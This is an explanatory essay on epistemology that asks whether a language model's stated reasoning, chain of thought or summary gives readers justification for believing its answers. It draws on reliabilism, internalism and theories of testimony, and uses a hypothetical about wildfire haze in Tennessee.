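# Can a language model's stated reasoning justify believing its answers?

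## What does it mean to ask whether a model's explanation justifies its answer?

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer people's questions, and most can also write out reasons for their answers. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has long been interested in reasons because a true belief seems to need some support before it counts as knowledge. Philosophers call that support justification. To ask whether a model's explanation justifies its answer is to ask whether the reasons it writes give a human reader justification for believing that answer. In 2024 a technology executive and two philosophers took opposite sides on this question.

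The executive was Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He spoke on a panel at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on 18 January 2024. Fortune (2024) covered the panel, and a recording is online as the Forum's *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024). According to the Forum's machine-made transcript, the moderator, Fareed Zakaria of CNN, asked whether engineers would ever work out why a neural network does what it does, or whether people would simply have to "trust the black box". Altman replied that he could not inspect the 100 trillion synapses in Zakaria's brain, but he could ask Zakaria for his reasoning and decide whether it sounded reasonable. He predicted that AI systems would likewise "explain to us in natural language, the steps from A to B", and that people could judge whether the steps were good without seeing every connection inside. He did expect researchers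 to "X-ray the brain of an AI" better than anyone can X-ray a human one, but he thought people would still ask for reasons when deciding whether to agree with a conclusion, as they do with each other.

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, philosophers at the University of Tennessee, replied later that year in VentureBeat. They concluded that a model asked to justify an answer produces only a convincing imitation of a justification. They argued that this deceives readers who do not realise it and gives those who do grounds to distrust the model.

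The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Zakaria had asked why the system does what it does, but Altman's reply ended up being about whether people agree with its conclusion. A listener can accept every step of someone's argument and still have no idea what went on in the speaker's head. The Forum's own write-up of the session, by Whiting (2024), in *Davos 2024*, ran the remark under the heading "AI will be able to explain its reasoning to us", and the word "its" implies more than a list of good steps. Kallay and Gehrman attacked that stronger claim. Their conclusion also covers whether the steps are any use to the reader, which needs a separate argument.

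### How a model writes an answer, and how it writes an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(next token | all the tokens so far). After "To be or not to", the token "be" gets a high probability. To produce a longer text, such as an essay, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process on the longer sequence.

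The probabilities come from training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides into two stages. In pretraining, developers gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, until it behaves like an assistant.

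Kallay and Gehrman rely heavily on this picture when they argue that a model extends patterns in language, so there is no reasoning behind its answers for it to share. This argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that, because developers trained a system to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The inference ignores posttraining and treats the goal of training as a full description of the trained system. A network might learn to predict the next line of a proof by doing something that deserves to be called reasoning. Millière and Buckner think that whether current models do this depends on what one means by reasoning and on evidence that researchers still dispute.

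Models give several kinds of explanation, and it matters which kind a reader is looking at. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as working before it gives its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to a prompting technique from 2022. Users who showed a model examples of written-out reasoning, or just told it to "think step by step", got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write a chain of thought without being asked, and these are called reasoning models. The technique can work because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The model can therefore use the chain as scratch paper to solve problems that need many steps in sequence, including some that no single pass through the network could solve. Researchers disagree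 about how closely the written chain matches the computation that produces the answer.

A model writes an after-the-fact explanation when a user has read its answer and asks why it gave it. This explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer, and it may not even draw on the chain of thought that did come first. OpenAI tells developers that, by default, its models from before GPT-5.6 carried over only the visible conversation from one turn to the next, not the earlier reasoning. When a user asked such a model "why did you say that?", its input included the question and the answer but not the reasoning it had written before answering. By default, the GPT-5.6 models do receive whatever earlier reasoning is available.

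Most users, if they see any working, see a third kind of text, a summary of the chain of thought. As of late 2026, the leading American companies all withhold the raw chain from people who use their flagship models through the standard API.

- Anthropic offers no setting that returns it. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Thinking* gives an empty field as the default and a summary as the option, and a different model writes the summary. Those two models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer itself.
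- OpenAI does not return the reasoning text of GPT-6.2 Astra.
- SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, encrypts the reasoning of Grok 4.7 and exposes summaries, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*.
- Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 models, as Google's *Gemini thinking* explains, although elsewhere Google tells app developers that they can view the "full thinking process" in its testing studios.

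There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can run on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to people who host the model how to pass the raw chain along.

A summary of a model's reasoning can look very little like step-by-step working. An earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* included a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to answer directly. Its only support for "Paris" is that the fact is well known, and the rest is about tone.

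Even specialists don't always distinguish a model's chain of thought from a summary of it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck later told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. But OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

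### Knowledge, and whose knowledge

On the traditional definition, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) gives the example of Mary, who believes that there are five oranges on the table because she has counted them. There are five, so she knows it. If she had guessed five and been right, she would have had a true belief but not knowledge. The idea that knowledge needs some kind of account as well as truth goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that the definition is incomplete, because a justified belief can still be true by luck.

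Kallay and Gehrman give an everyday example. Suppose a friend tells you that today's haze in Tennessee comes from wildfires in western Canada. You might take the friend's word for it. But if the same friend had seriously insisted yesterday that snake fights are a routine part of defending a doctoral dissertation, you would want to hear why the friend thinks the haze is smoke.

Replace the friend with a language model. A woman in Knoxville looks out at a grey sky and asks a model what is causing it. The answer is that the haze is smoke from Canadian wildfires, and the model gives four steps in support:

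1. Large fires are burning in western Canada.
2. The wind has been blowing from there towards Tennessee.
3. Satellite images show a band of smoke stretching from the fires to the state.
4. Air monitors in Tennessee are recording high levels of the fine particles found in smoke.

Suppose that the answer is true. Does she now know what is causing the haze?

It depends partly on why she believes it. Suppose her neighbour has read all four facts in the morning paper and also believes that the haze is Canadian smoke, but only because he blames Canada for everything. He has excellent reasons for the belief, but he doesn't hold it because of them. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Most of them would deny that the neighbour knows the haze is Canadian smoke, since he would have blamed Canada whatever the paper had printed.

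Kallay and Gehrman find much the same failing in the model. They grant that evidence for a true answer probably exists somewhere in its training text, but object that this evidence played no role in the output. Even if they are right, that is a failing in the model, not in the woman in Knoxville. If she reads the four steps and believes the answer because of them, her belief has a basis that the neighbour's lacks, whatever process produced them. It may be a poor basis, but showing that takes a further argument about how she can reasonably use steps from such a source.

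Whether the model knows that the haze is smoke is a separate question from whether the woman comes to know it by reading what the model wrote. Fierro and colleagues address the first question by examining what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model, and by surveying 100 philosophers and computer scientists on whether such a system can really be said to know anything. Answering the first question requires deciding what it would mean for a program to believe something and what would count as its justification. The second question doesn't require this, because the woman clearly has beliefs, and people learn the temperature from thermometers without first deciding whether thermometers know anything. Altman's promise at Davos was about people like her, and so is the question of whether an explanation justifies an answer.

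### Three uses of an explanation

If she has an hour to spare, she can open a fire map, look up the wind, find the satellite picture and read the nearest air monitor. She is then treating the explanation as an argument to check for herself, so it has to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its steps follow. How the model arrived at it seems to matter much less, since she is relying on the map and the monitor. Kallay and Gehrman find nothing wrong with similar uses, such as programmers letting a model draft code and then reworking it with their own expertise, or speechwriters checking every fact before the candidate goes on stage. Their acceptance of these uses is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no justification at all".

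They would reply, fairly, that most people turn to AI precisely where they lack expertise. A teenager stuck on algebra cannot check the algebra. A reader in that position may still treat the explanation as a sign that the source is reliable. She may think, for example, that a program that mentions wind direction and particle readings probably gets this sort of question right. Whether that inference is justified depends on whether answers with good-looking explanations are true more often than answers with poor ones or none. If a model gives equally convincing explanations for its true answers and its false ones, the explanation is no evidence either way. Altman's test at Davos, whether the reasoning "sounds reasonable to me", measures how convincing an explanation is to the listener. That may be a decent guide to soundness for someone who knows the subject, but it is a much weaker one for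 the teenager.

Zakaria wanted to know why the system gave its answer. An explanation used this way reports the model's own grounds, and it must be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the answer. Suppose the model's answer about the haze came from a pattern in old news stories, in which questions about hazy summer skies in Tennessee tend to appear near the words "Canadian wildfires", and today's wind and air had no influence. All four steps could still be true and the argument sound, but the explanation would be false as a report of how the model reached its answer. The woman would have good reason to care, because the same model would give the same answer on a day when the haze was ordinary humidity.

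A faithful explanation can also be a weak argument. A model might write that summer haze in Tennessee is often Canadian smoke and that today's haze is therefore Canadian smoke too. Even if this accurately reports the model's grounds, it gives the conclusion only weak support. A reader who learned this would at least know not to rely much on the answer.

The companies hide the raw chain, which affects some of these uses much more than others. A reader with a fire map can check an argument in a summary about as well as in the original, provided the summary keeps all the steps. A reader who wants to know the model's own grounds is much worse off. With Claude, for instance, she gets one model's account of what another model wrote, and even a perfect summary could be no more faithful to those grounds than the hidden text is.

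## Must the reader have reasons, or is a reliable source enough?

Suppose the woman in Knoxville reads only the answer, "smoke from Canadian wildfires", and believes it without reading the four steps. She is right, and the model is nearly always right about this sort of question, but she has never looked into its record and couldn't say why anyone should trust it. Reliabilists think her belief may well be justified, because they hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Internalists think that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer on reflection, and she would find little to justify this one. If the reliabilists are right, she lost no justification by skipping the explanation.

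### The case for reliability

Goldman (1979) gave reliabilism its best-known form in *What Is Justified Belief?*, which starts from ordinary judgements. People call a belief unjustified when it comes from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalisation, and justified when it comes from perception, memory, introspection or good reasoning. Goldman's explanation is that the first group of processes often leads to error, while the second mostly leads to the truth. Reliability also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, and people who get a good look are also right more often. Goldman did not specify how reliable a process must be, because the everyday idea of justification is vague, but he did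 not require perfection.

Because the theory concerns how a belief was formed, it correctly implies that the neighbour who blames Canada for everything has an unjustified belief about the weather. Prejudice produced his belief, regardless of what he had read in the paper, and prejudice is an unreliable way to form beliefs about the weather. Reasoning needs an extra condition, because even perfect logic can lead to false conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore held that a belief reached by reasoning is justified only if the reasoning usually leads from true premises to true conclusions and the person is already justified in believing the premises. Even if a reader reasons flawlessly from a model's four steps, her reasoning doesn't justify her conclusion unless she was already justified in believing the steps.

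Goldman's best argument concerns forgotten evidence. A man believes that Lincoln was born in 1809. He learned it years ago from an excellent source, but he has forgotten which one and could not defend the date if asked. It seems wrong to say that his belief stopped being justified when he forgot the source. Much of what adults know about history and geography is like this. Young children and animals never had any views about where their beliefs come from, and Goldman thought that they too have justified beliefs. If justification required reasons that the believer could produce, much of what people seem to know would not count as knowledge.

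### The case for reasons

Internalists can answer that the man does have a reason, since he seems to remember the date clearly. They disagree about what counts as internal. Some require that the believer be able to become aware of whatever justifies the belief. In *Internalism Defended* (2001), Feldman and Conee prefer to say that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things. In their earlier *Evidentialism* (1985), they had proposed that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified.

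Feldman and Conee argue for internalism by comparing pairs of people. Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that it is very warm today because yesterday's paper forecast it. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, which makes his belief better justified than Ray's. In another example, an expert and a novice get the same view of a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is a woodpecker, because the novice doesn't know what woodpeckers look like. In each pair, the better justified person has an experience or knowledge that the other lacks, and Feldman and Conee see no need to appeal to anything outside the mind to explain the difference. They admit that a few examples cannot prove the general claim.

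The examples also threaten reliabilism less than they seem to. A reliabilist would rank Bob above Ray too, because going outside is a more accurate way to tell the temperature than reading yesterday's forecast. Separating the theories requires people whose minds are alike but whose reliability differs. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives a version of one well-known case of this kind. Renée's life seems ordinary to her, but a demon is causing all her experiences, and the coffee cup and the dog she seems to see are not there. Her apparent eyesight is very unreliable, yet many people feel that she is as justified in believing in the cup as anyone else would be with the same experiences.

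The same problem can arise without a demon. Suppose the woman in Knoxville and a friend in Memphis use the same app, and each has checked a hundred of its answers and found nearly all of them correct. Overnight, a hacker replaces the model on the friend's phone with one that makes up its answers, without changing anything she can see. In the morning both women ask a question and believe the reply. Internalists will say they are equally justified. Simple reliabilism seems to imply that the friend isn't justified, although she has done nothing differently.

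Some reliabilists accept this and say that the friend is blameless but not justified. Beddor illustrates the distinction with a driver whose speedometer has just failed and shows 59 miles an hour when the car is doing 61. The limit is 60, so the driver has broken it, but with a good excuse. Beddor doubts that this fully explains the intuition about Renée, because she seems to believe what she ought to. It would be odd to tell her to suspend judgement about the coffee, and just as odd to tell the friend in Memphis to distrust an app that had passed every test she gave it.

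### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

Renée is a case of justification without reliability. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) summarises his example. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or voice. BonJour judges that Norman's belief isn't justified, but reliabilism seems to imply that it is, because a reliable process produced it.

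Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, discusses Keith Lehrer's case of Mr. Truetemp at length. A surgeon has put a tiny device in Truetemp's head without his knowledge. It measures the temperature very accurately and causes him to think of the figure. He is a little puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this and answers, "Surely not." Few people would deny that he knew it if he had read the same figure off a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer need not be more accurate than the device, but Truetemp knows what the thermometer is and what it is for.

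A reader who trusts a model without knowing anything about its record is in some ways like both men, because her source gets things right but, as far as she can tell, might just as well get them wrong. BonJour later objected that the beliefs of another clairvoyant, Amanda, were no better than stray hunches from her own point of view. The same objection seems to apply to a reader who would have believed a bad model just as readily.

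Unlike Norman, though, she knows where her belief came from. A company built the program to answer questions, and many people find it useful, which gives her a weak reason to believe its answer. A reader in Norman's position would be somebody who had never heard of language models, came across a text box, typed in a question and believed whatever appeared. Most real readers also have a reason for doubt that Norman lacks, because they have heard that these programs make things up. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, almost three hundred years after Leonardo's death. It gave them a better date that July, and current models are far more accurate, but a reader who remembers such stories still has some reason to doubt the answer.

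### How reliabilists reply

Goldman agreed that Norman and Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, and tried to explain the impression away. On his later account, people compare each new case with a mental list of ways of forming beliefs, which they have classed as good or bad by how reliable they think each is. Clairvoyance resembles other supposed psychic powers, which most people distrust, so they judge Norman unjustified even though the story stipulates that his power works. Nagel finds this less convincing for Truetemp, whose device doesn't resemble anything classed as bad. If his case merely fails to match a good example, one might expect people to have no clear opinion about him. If Goldman is right, people's verdicts on the woman in Knoxville depend on how they had already classified chatbots, and so are poor evidence about whether her belief is justified.

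Nagel herself replies that the two subjects are not reliable after all. In both stories, a thought occurs to the person, who then accepts it. Truetemp notices something odd about his temperature thoughts and endorses them anyway. People deciding whether to accept an odd thought normally depend on the reasons they can bring to mind, and someone who accepts such thoughts without any reasons will often be wrong. So although the device is reliable, the whole process that produces Truetemp's belief is not. An internalist can object that the surgeon has made Truetemp gullible only about temperatures, where gullibility does him no harm.

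That objection is harder to make on behalf of a reader, because no surgeon has adjusted her trust to fit how good the model is. If she stops to consider an answer, has no basis for judging it and believes it anyway, she is following a habit that would lead her to believe false answers from other programs.

The most important reply for readers concerns defeaters, meaning information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Goldman introduced the idea with the example of Jones, who has good memories of being seven. His parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are invented. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he ignores them and keeps believing his memories. His beliefs no longer seem justified, even though the memories are reliable. Goldman therefore added the condition that a reliable process justifies a belief only if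 no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give it up. Jones could have used such a process by thinking about what his parents had told him.

Goldman meant that people should recall and think through the evidence they already have, not that they must collect more. The woman in Knoxville therefore need not research the model's record before believing it. But if a meteorologist she trusts has told her that this model is usually wrong about air quality, she cannot ignore that, even if the meteorologist is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Goldman's condition has trouble with defeaters that are themselves defeated, as when she later learns that the meteorologist was thinking of a different product.

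Goldman suggested in 1986 that a defeater might also explain what is wrong with Norman's belief. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several other reliabilist replies fail and that reliabilists' best hope is higher-order defeat, which comes from information about whether one's way of forming a belief is any good. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's argument rests on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to believe responsibly.

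Reliabilists who accept defeaters are closer to internalists than they first appear, because what the believer has in mind now matters to them too. Beddor thinks the most promising form of reliabilism will borrow from the view that justification depends on evidence. The two sides still disagree about someone who has no reason either to trust or to doubt a source, but few people who use language models today are in that position.

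### Which process has to be reliable?

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which arises regardless of what the believer is aware of. The problem is to say which description of a belief-forming process determines the reliability that counts. Suppose Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief can be described as vision, as perception, or as seeing a maple tree in good light. Each description covers a different set of occasions, and people may be right more often on some of those sets than on others. Goldman recognized the problem in 1979. If we describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether that one belief was true.

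A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. People ask a language model 1,000 questions, of which 900 are common and 100 are rare. The model answers 98% of the common questions correctly but only 40% of the rare ones. Half of the rare questions are about chemistry and half are about local history.

| How one describes the process | Questions | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the model | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% |
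| Believing it on common questions | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Believing it on rare questions | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Believing it on rare chemistry questions | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Believing it on rare local history questions | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Suppose a man asks the model when his village's mill burned down and believes the answer. Whether he used a reliable process depends on how we describe that process. Believing the model in general leads to a true belief 92.2% of the time. Believing it on rare questions leads to a false belief more often than not, and believing it on local history does so nine times out of ten. The 92.2% also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them were rare, the same model would score 69%.

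Heersmink and colleagues report critics' view that language models are probably reliable only on subjects their training text covers well. They add that users can't tell which subjects those are, because companies don't disclose enough about the data.

Reliabilists have proposed several ways to choose the right description. One is to use the description people would naturally give. In experiments, people who watched characters reach conclusions largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. They would probably say that the man with the mill asked a chatbot. On that description, the relevant figure is 92.2%, which implies that he is justified. Jack Lyons proposed a much finer description, which specifies the mental procedure that produced the belief and every psychological factor that affects it, such as attention. That may work for Smith and his tree. But it may not separate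 common questions from rare ones either, because the difference lies in the model's training, and the man's mental process may be the same in both cases.

For the model's reliability to affect whether a reader is justified, the model has to count as part of the process that forms her belief. Goldman, with some hesitation, restricted belief-forming processes to what happens inside the believer's nervous system. He also considered a man who believes whatever the Pope asserts. He thought people would not regard the man's beliefs as justified even if the Pope were infallible, so he suggested that a process should count only if it can take beliefs with any content as its input. On that suggestion, "believing whatever this model says" would not count either, and the relevant process would have to be a much broader one, such as believing what one reads. So Goldman's version of reliabilism does not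 clearly imply that a reader is justified just because her model is excellent. Later reliabilists, such as Sanford Goldberg, do let the reliability of a human informant help determine whether the listener is justified, and extending this to models would be a natural step.

Internalists avoid this version of the problem. If the man knows only that the model scored 92.2% on a fair sample of questions, and has no idea that his question is unusual, he has a good reason to believe the answer, even though it is probably wrong. An internalist can say that he believed reasonably and was unlucky. If he does realise that few people have written about his village's mill, the overall score no longer gives him much support, and a reliabilist would say that he has a defeater.

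### Knowing that the source is reliable

Some philosophers recognise two grades of knowledge instead of choosing between the two theories. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which roughly requires only that a reliable process produced a true belief, from reflective knowledge, which also requires some awareness that the process is reliable. Truetemp might have animal knowledge of the temperature. If he found out about the device and tested it, he would also have reflective knowledge.

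Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies this distinction to models. Hila grants that models have something like animal knowledge, but argues that they have no access to the reasons why what they have learned is well founded. On this account, they reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but cannot add justification of their own. Hila compares someone who follows the proof of a mathematical theorem with someone who accepts the theorem because mathematicians have checked it. Both may be right, but only the first understands why the theorem is true. Hila worries that if people habitually take correct answers from models, fewer of them will understand the grounds for what they believe, and fewer will then be able to correct or extend what everyone relies on.

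Models now sometimes do more than pass on what people have already justified, as when OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which nobody had solved before. The worry about readers remains either way, and so does the question of what a reader should do when she can't follow the reasons herself. Hila accepts that everyone must take most things on trust, as a commuter does when she crosses a bridge without doing the engineering, but asks people to keep assessing how reliable their sources are. A reader can do this whether or not the model has reflective knowledge of its own, because she can have the awareness of reliability that Sosa's higher grade of knowledge requires.

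A model's record of correct answers supports a reader's trust only if she, or someone she has reason to trust, has checked the answers against something other than the model's own output. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows without any prior reason to trust it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she has never looked in the tank, and her method could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. A reader makes the same mistake if she asks a model twenty questions, accepts all twenty answers and concludes that it has a perfect record.

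### Trusting a computation that nobody can follow

Scientists have the same problem on a larger scale, because they use programs whose workings no one can fully trace. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that scientists can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque computer simulation if they have good grounds for thinking it is reliable. They called this position computational reliabilism. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, makes a similar case for AI and lists much the same grounds. Developers can check that a program does what they designed it to do, compare its outputs with known results, test whether the outputs survive small changes, review its past performance, and draw on expert knowledge.

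For the question about the haze, a tester might ask the model about 500 past hazy days whose causes air-quality scientists have established, and count how many it gets right. The tester could then rephrase the questions and see whether the answers change. Neither test requires knowing what goes on inside the network or reading its explanations.

Peters was replying to Inkeri Koskinen, who argued in 2023 that scientists need to be able to trust someone who can take responsibility for each instrument. With an opaque AI system, she said, no one understands the instrument fully enough to do so. Peters answers that this standard is too strict, since parents are responsible for a three-year-old without knowing why he does everything he does. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may not be the ones that led them to it. Peters argues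 that their work is trustworthy because of the system of checks around them, and that developers can build similar checks around AI. He concedes that the present checks on AI may be weaker than those on scientists.

Heersmink and colleagues are less optimistic about ordinary users. They think a track record is a good guide in principle, but that a user who knows little about a model's training can't tell which questions its record applies to. A model that has passed medical and legal exams may still fail on a question about a village mill. This is the generality problem again, and it is worse for a chatbot than for most scientific instruments. A laboratory can test a galaxy-classifying program on galaxies before using it to classify more of them. People ask a chatbot about anything, so some of their questions will be unlike any the testers tried.

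### Does she need the four steps?

For a reliabilist, the woman in Knoxville doesn't need an explanation. If believing the model on questions like hers is a reliable process, and she has no defeater, her belief is justified, even if the model gives no steps or gives bad ones that she never reads. Reading the steps could still give her a reason for doubt, for example if one step has the wind coming from the north and she can see from the flags outside that it's coming from the south.

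An internalist requires her to have a reason she can call to mind, but it need not be about smoke. She might know that a weather service tested the model on several hundred hazy days like this one and that it was right 98% of the time. That record would strongly support the answer even if she saw none of the model's steps. The four steps bear on the haze itself, so they give her a different sort of reason, but only if she has some justification for believing them. If she can't check them and knows nothing about the model, she may have less reason to believe the answer than someone who knows only the model's test score.

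## Can a reader gain knowledge from a source that may know nothing?

A reader would probably get the model's test score the same way she got its answer, by reading a claim she hasn't checked. Philosophers call learning something from what someone says "testimony". People learn nearly everything they know about history, science and distant places this way, as well as their own birthdays. Philosophers developed their theories of testimony for human speakers, who usually believe what they say and can be held responsible when it is false. A language model may have no beliefs, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. If testimony depends on the speaker's beliefs or responsibility, a reader may be unable to gain knowledge from a model this way, however accurate it is.

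### Taking someone's word

Suppose a stranger at a bus stop tells the woman in Knoxville that the haze is smoke from Canada. Reductionists think she is justified in believing it only if she has positive reasons to think the stranger reliable and no unanswered reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that those positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The view goes back at least to David Hume, and its name comes from the idea that testimony reduces to other sources of justification. In this case, she hears the stranger speak, remembers that people who say such things have usually been right, and infers that this one probably is too. Without such a requirement, reductionists argue, people could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger they had no particular reason to doubt.

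Global reductionists ask only for reasons to think that people's word is reliable in general. Critics reply that hardly anyone has checked enough of it first hand, and that using Bill's word to check Alice's only raises the same question about Bill. Testimony also varies widely in reliability. Your friends are probably right about what music they like and less often right about politics. Local reductionists therefore ask for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Their version suits models better. If the woman has cooked thirty good dinners from an app's recipes, she has learned little about whether the app can identify smoke. She would learn more by asking it about the weather on thirty mornings and looking out of the window after each answer.

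Reductionism sets a high standard for trusting testimony. A traveller in a foreign city who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the passer-by. Reductionism also seems to imply that three-year-olds aren't justified in believing their parents. A model's users can meet the standard more easily than the traveller can. Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that they can ask the same question repeatedly with small changes, which would be rude with a person, and that millions of people can share what they find about one system's faults. But a reader who relies on other people's reports is relying on testimony again, so a strict reductionist will ask why she trusts them.

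Anti-reductionists think that she needs no positive reasons. A hearer, they say, has a default right to believe what people tell her, and she loses it only if she has a reason for doubt that her other evidence doesn't override. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. If so, the woman may believe the stranger at once, but it is less clear that she may do the same with an app, because Reid's argument was about human nature. A program has no inborn tendency to tell the truth, although developers do train models to give accurate answers.

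The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, that reports that hungry tigers have eaten several of their friends. The person who finds it has no reason to doubt the report, but also no idea whether aliens write diaries, novels or lies. It seems irrational to believe the report. Somebody using a language model for the first time would be in a similar position. An anti-reductionist can answer that most readers have used one before, but appealing to that experience already gives positive reasons for belief.

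Another way to defend default trust is to say that readers filter out bad answers as they go. Iizuka reports that the philosopher Adam Carter took this optimistic line about ChatGPT in a 2023 talk, and works out what filtering could achieve. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are true, and *b* the chance that the reader judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Of the answers she believes, the share that are true is

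*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a poor model is right 60% of the time and a reader judges its answers correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, she believes 540 of the 600 true ones and 40 of the 400 false ones, so 93% of the answers she believes are true.

Iizuka does not claim that real readers are this good, and notes that people who unconsciously treat a program as a person may apply the wrong filter. The result depends heavily on how well readers reject falsehoods. If the reader still believes 540 of the true answers but also 320 of the false ones, because they sound just as sensible, only 63% of her beliefs are true, which is little better than if she had believed every answer.

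Lackey's own theory draws on both sides, requiring that the hearer have enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational and that the speaker actually be reliable. This fits an ordinary user of a model better than either stricter view. Her past experience with the app makes it reasonable to consult it, but cannot show that it is accurate about smoke. Whether her belief is justified therefore depends partly on the model's actual accuracy, which she may never learn.

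Defenders of the assurance view think that these theories overlook the relationship between speaker and listener. When a friend tells you that the haze is smoke, he gives you his word and invites you to rely on it. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, but an assurance supports a belief only because the speaker intends it to. On this view, your belief is justified at least partly because your friend takes responsibility for its truth, and this is not a matter of evidence. If he is wrong, you can complain to him in particular. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes such commitments as directed from one speaker to another and argues that chatbots' speech leaves a gap where they should be. On the assurance view, the woman can get an accurate sentence from her app, but not the assurance her friend would have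 given her.

A person who reads a model's answer may not be missing any justification. Lackey imagines Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has assured only you, but you and Evelyn know the same things about him and are equally good at judging what people say, so your belief seems no better justified than hers. The reader is in much the same position as Evelyn. If Evelyn can learn that the shop is open, the lack of an assurance doesn't by itself stop the reader from learning that the haze is smoke. The reader does have no one to complain to, which may matter a great deal for other reasons.

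### Must the speaker know?

Many philosophers have held that a hearer can know something by testimony only if the speaker knows it. They often compare testimony with memory. Just as you can't remember that the bakery is closed on Mondays if you never knew it, you seemingly can't learn it from someone who doesn't know it.

If the principle is true, it matters a lot whether models know anything. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people that question, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

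| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human things can know, so most weren't simply reserving knowledge for humans. But the survey is small (11% of the philosophers is about six people) and dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. The specialists surveyed also disagreed about what knowledge is, as well as about models. Still, anyone who shares the philosophers' majority view and accepts the principle has to conclude that nobody has ever learned anything from a language model by testimony.

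Lackey's best-known case suggests that the principle is false. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a creationist who has read the textbooks on evolution but rejects them. In a biology lesson she tells her pupils, accurately, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella does not know this, because she does not believe it, but the children seem to know it, just as they would if a teacher who accepted evolution had taught them.

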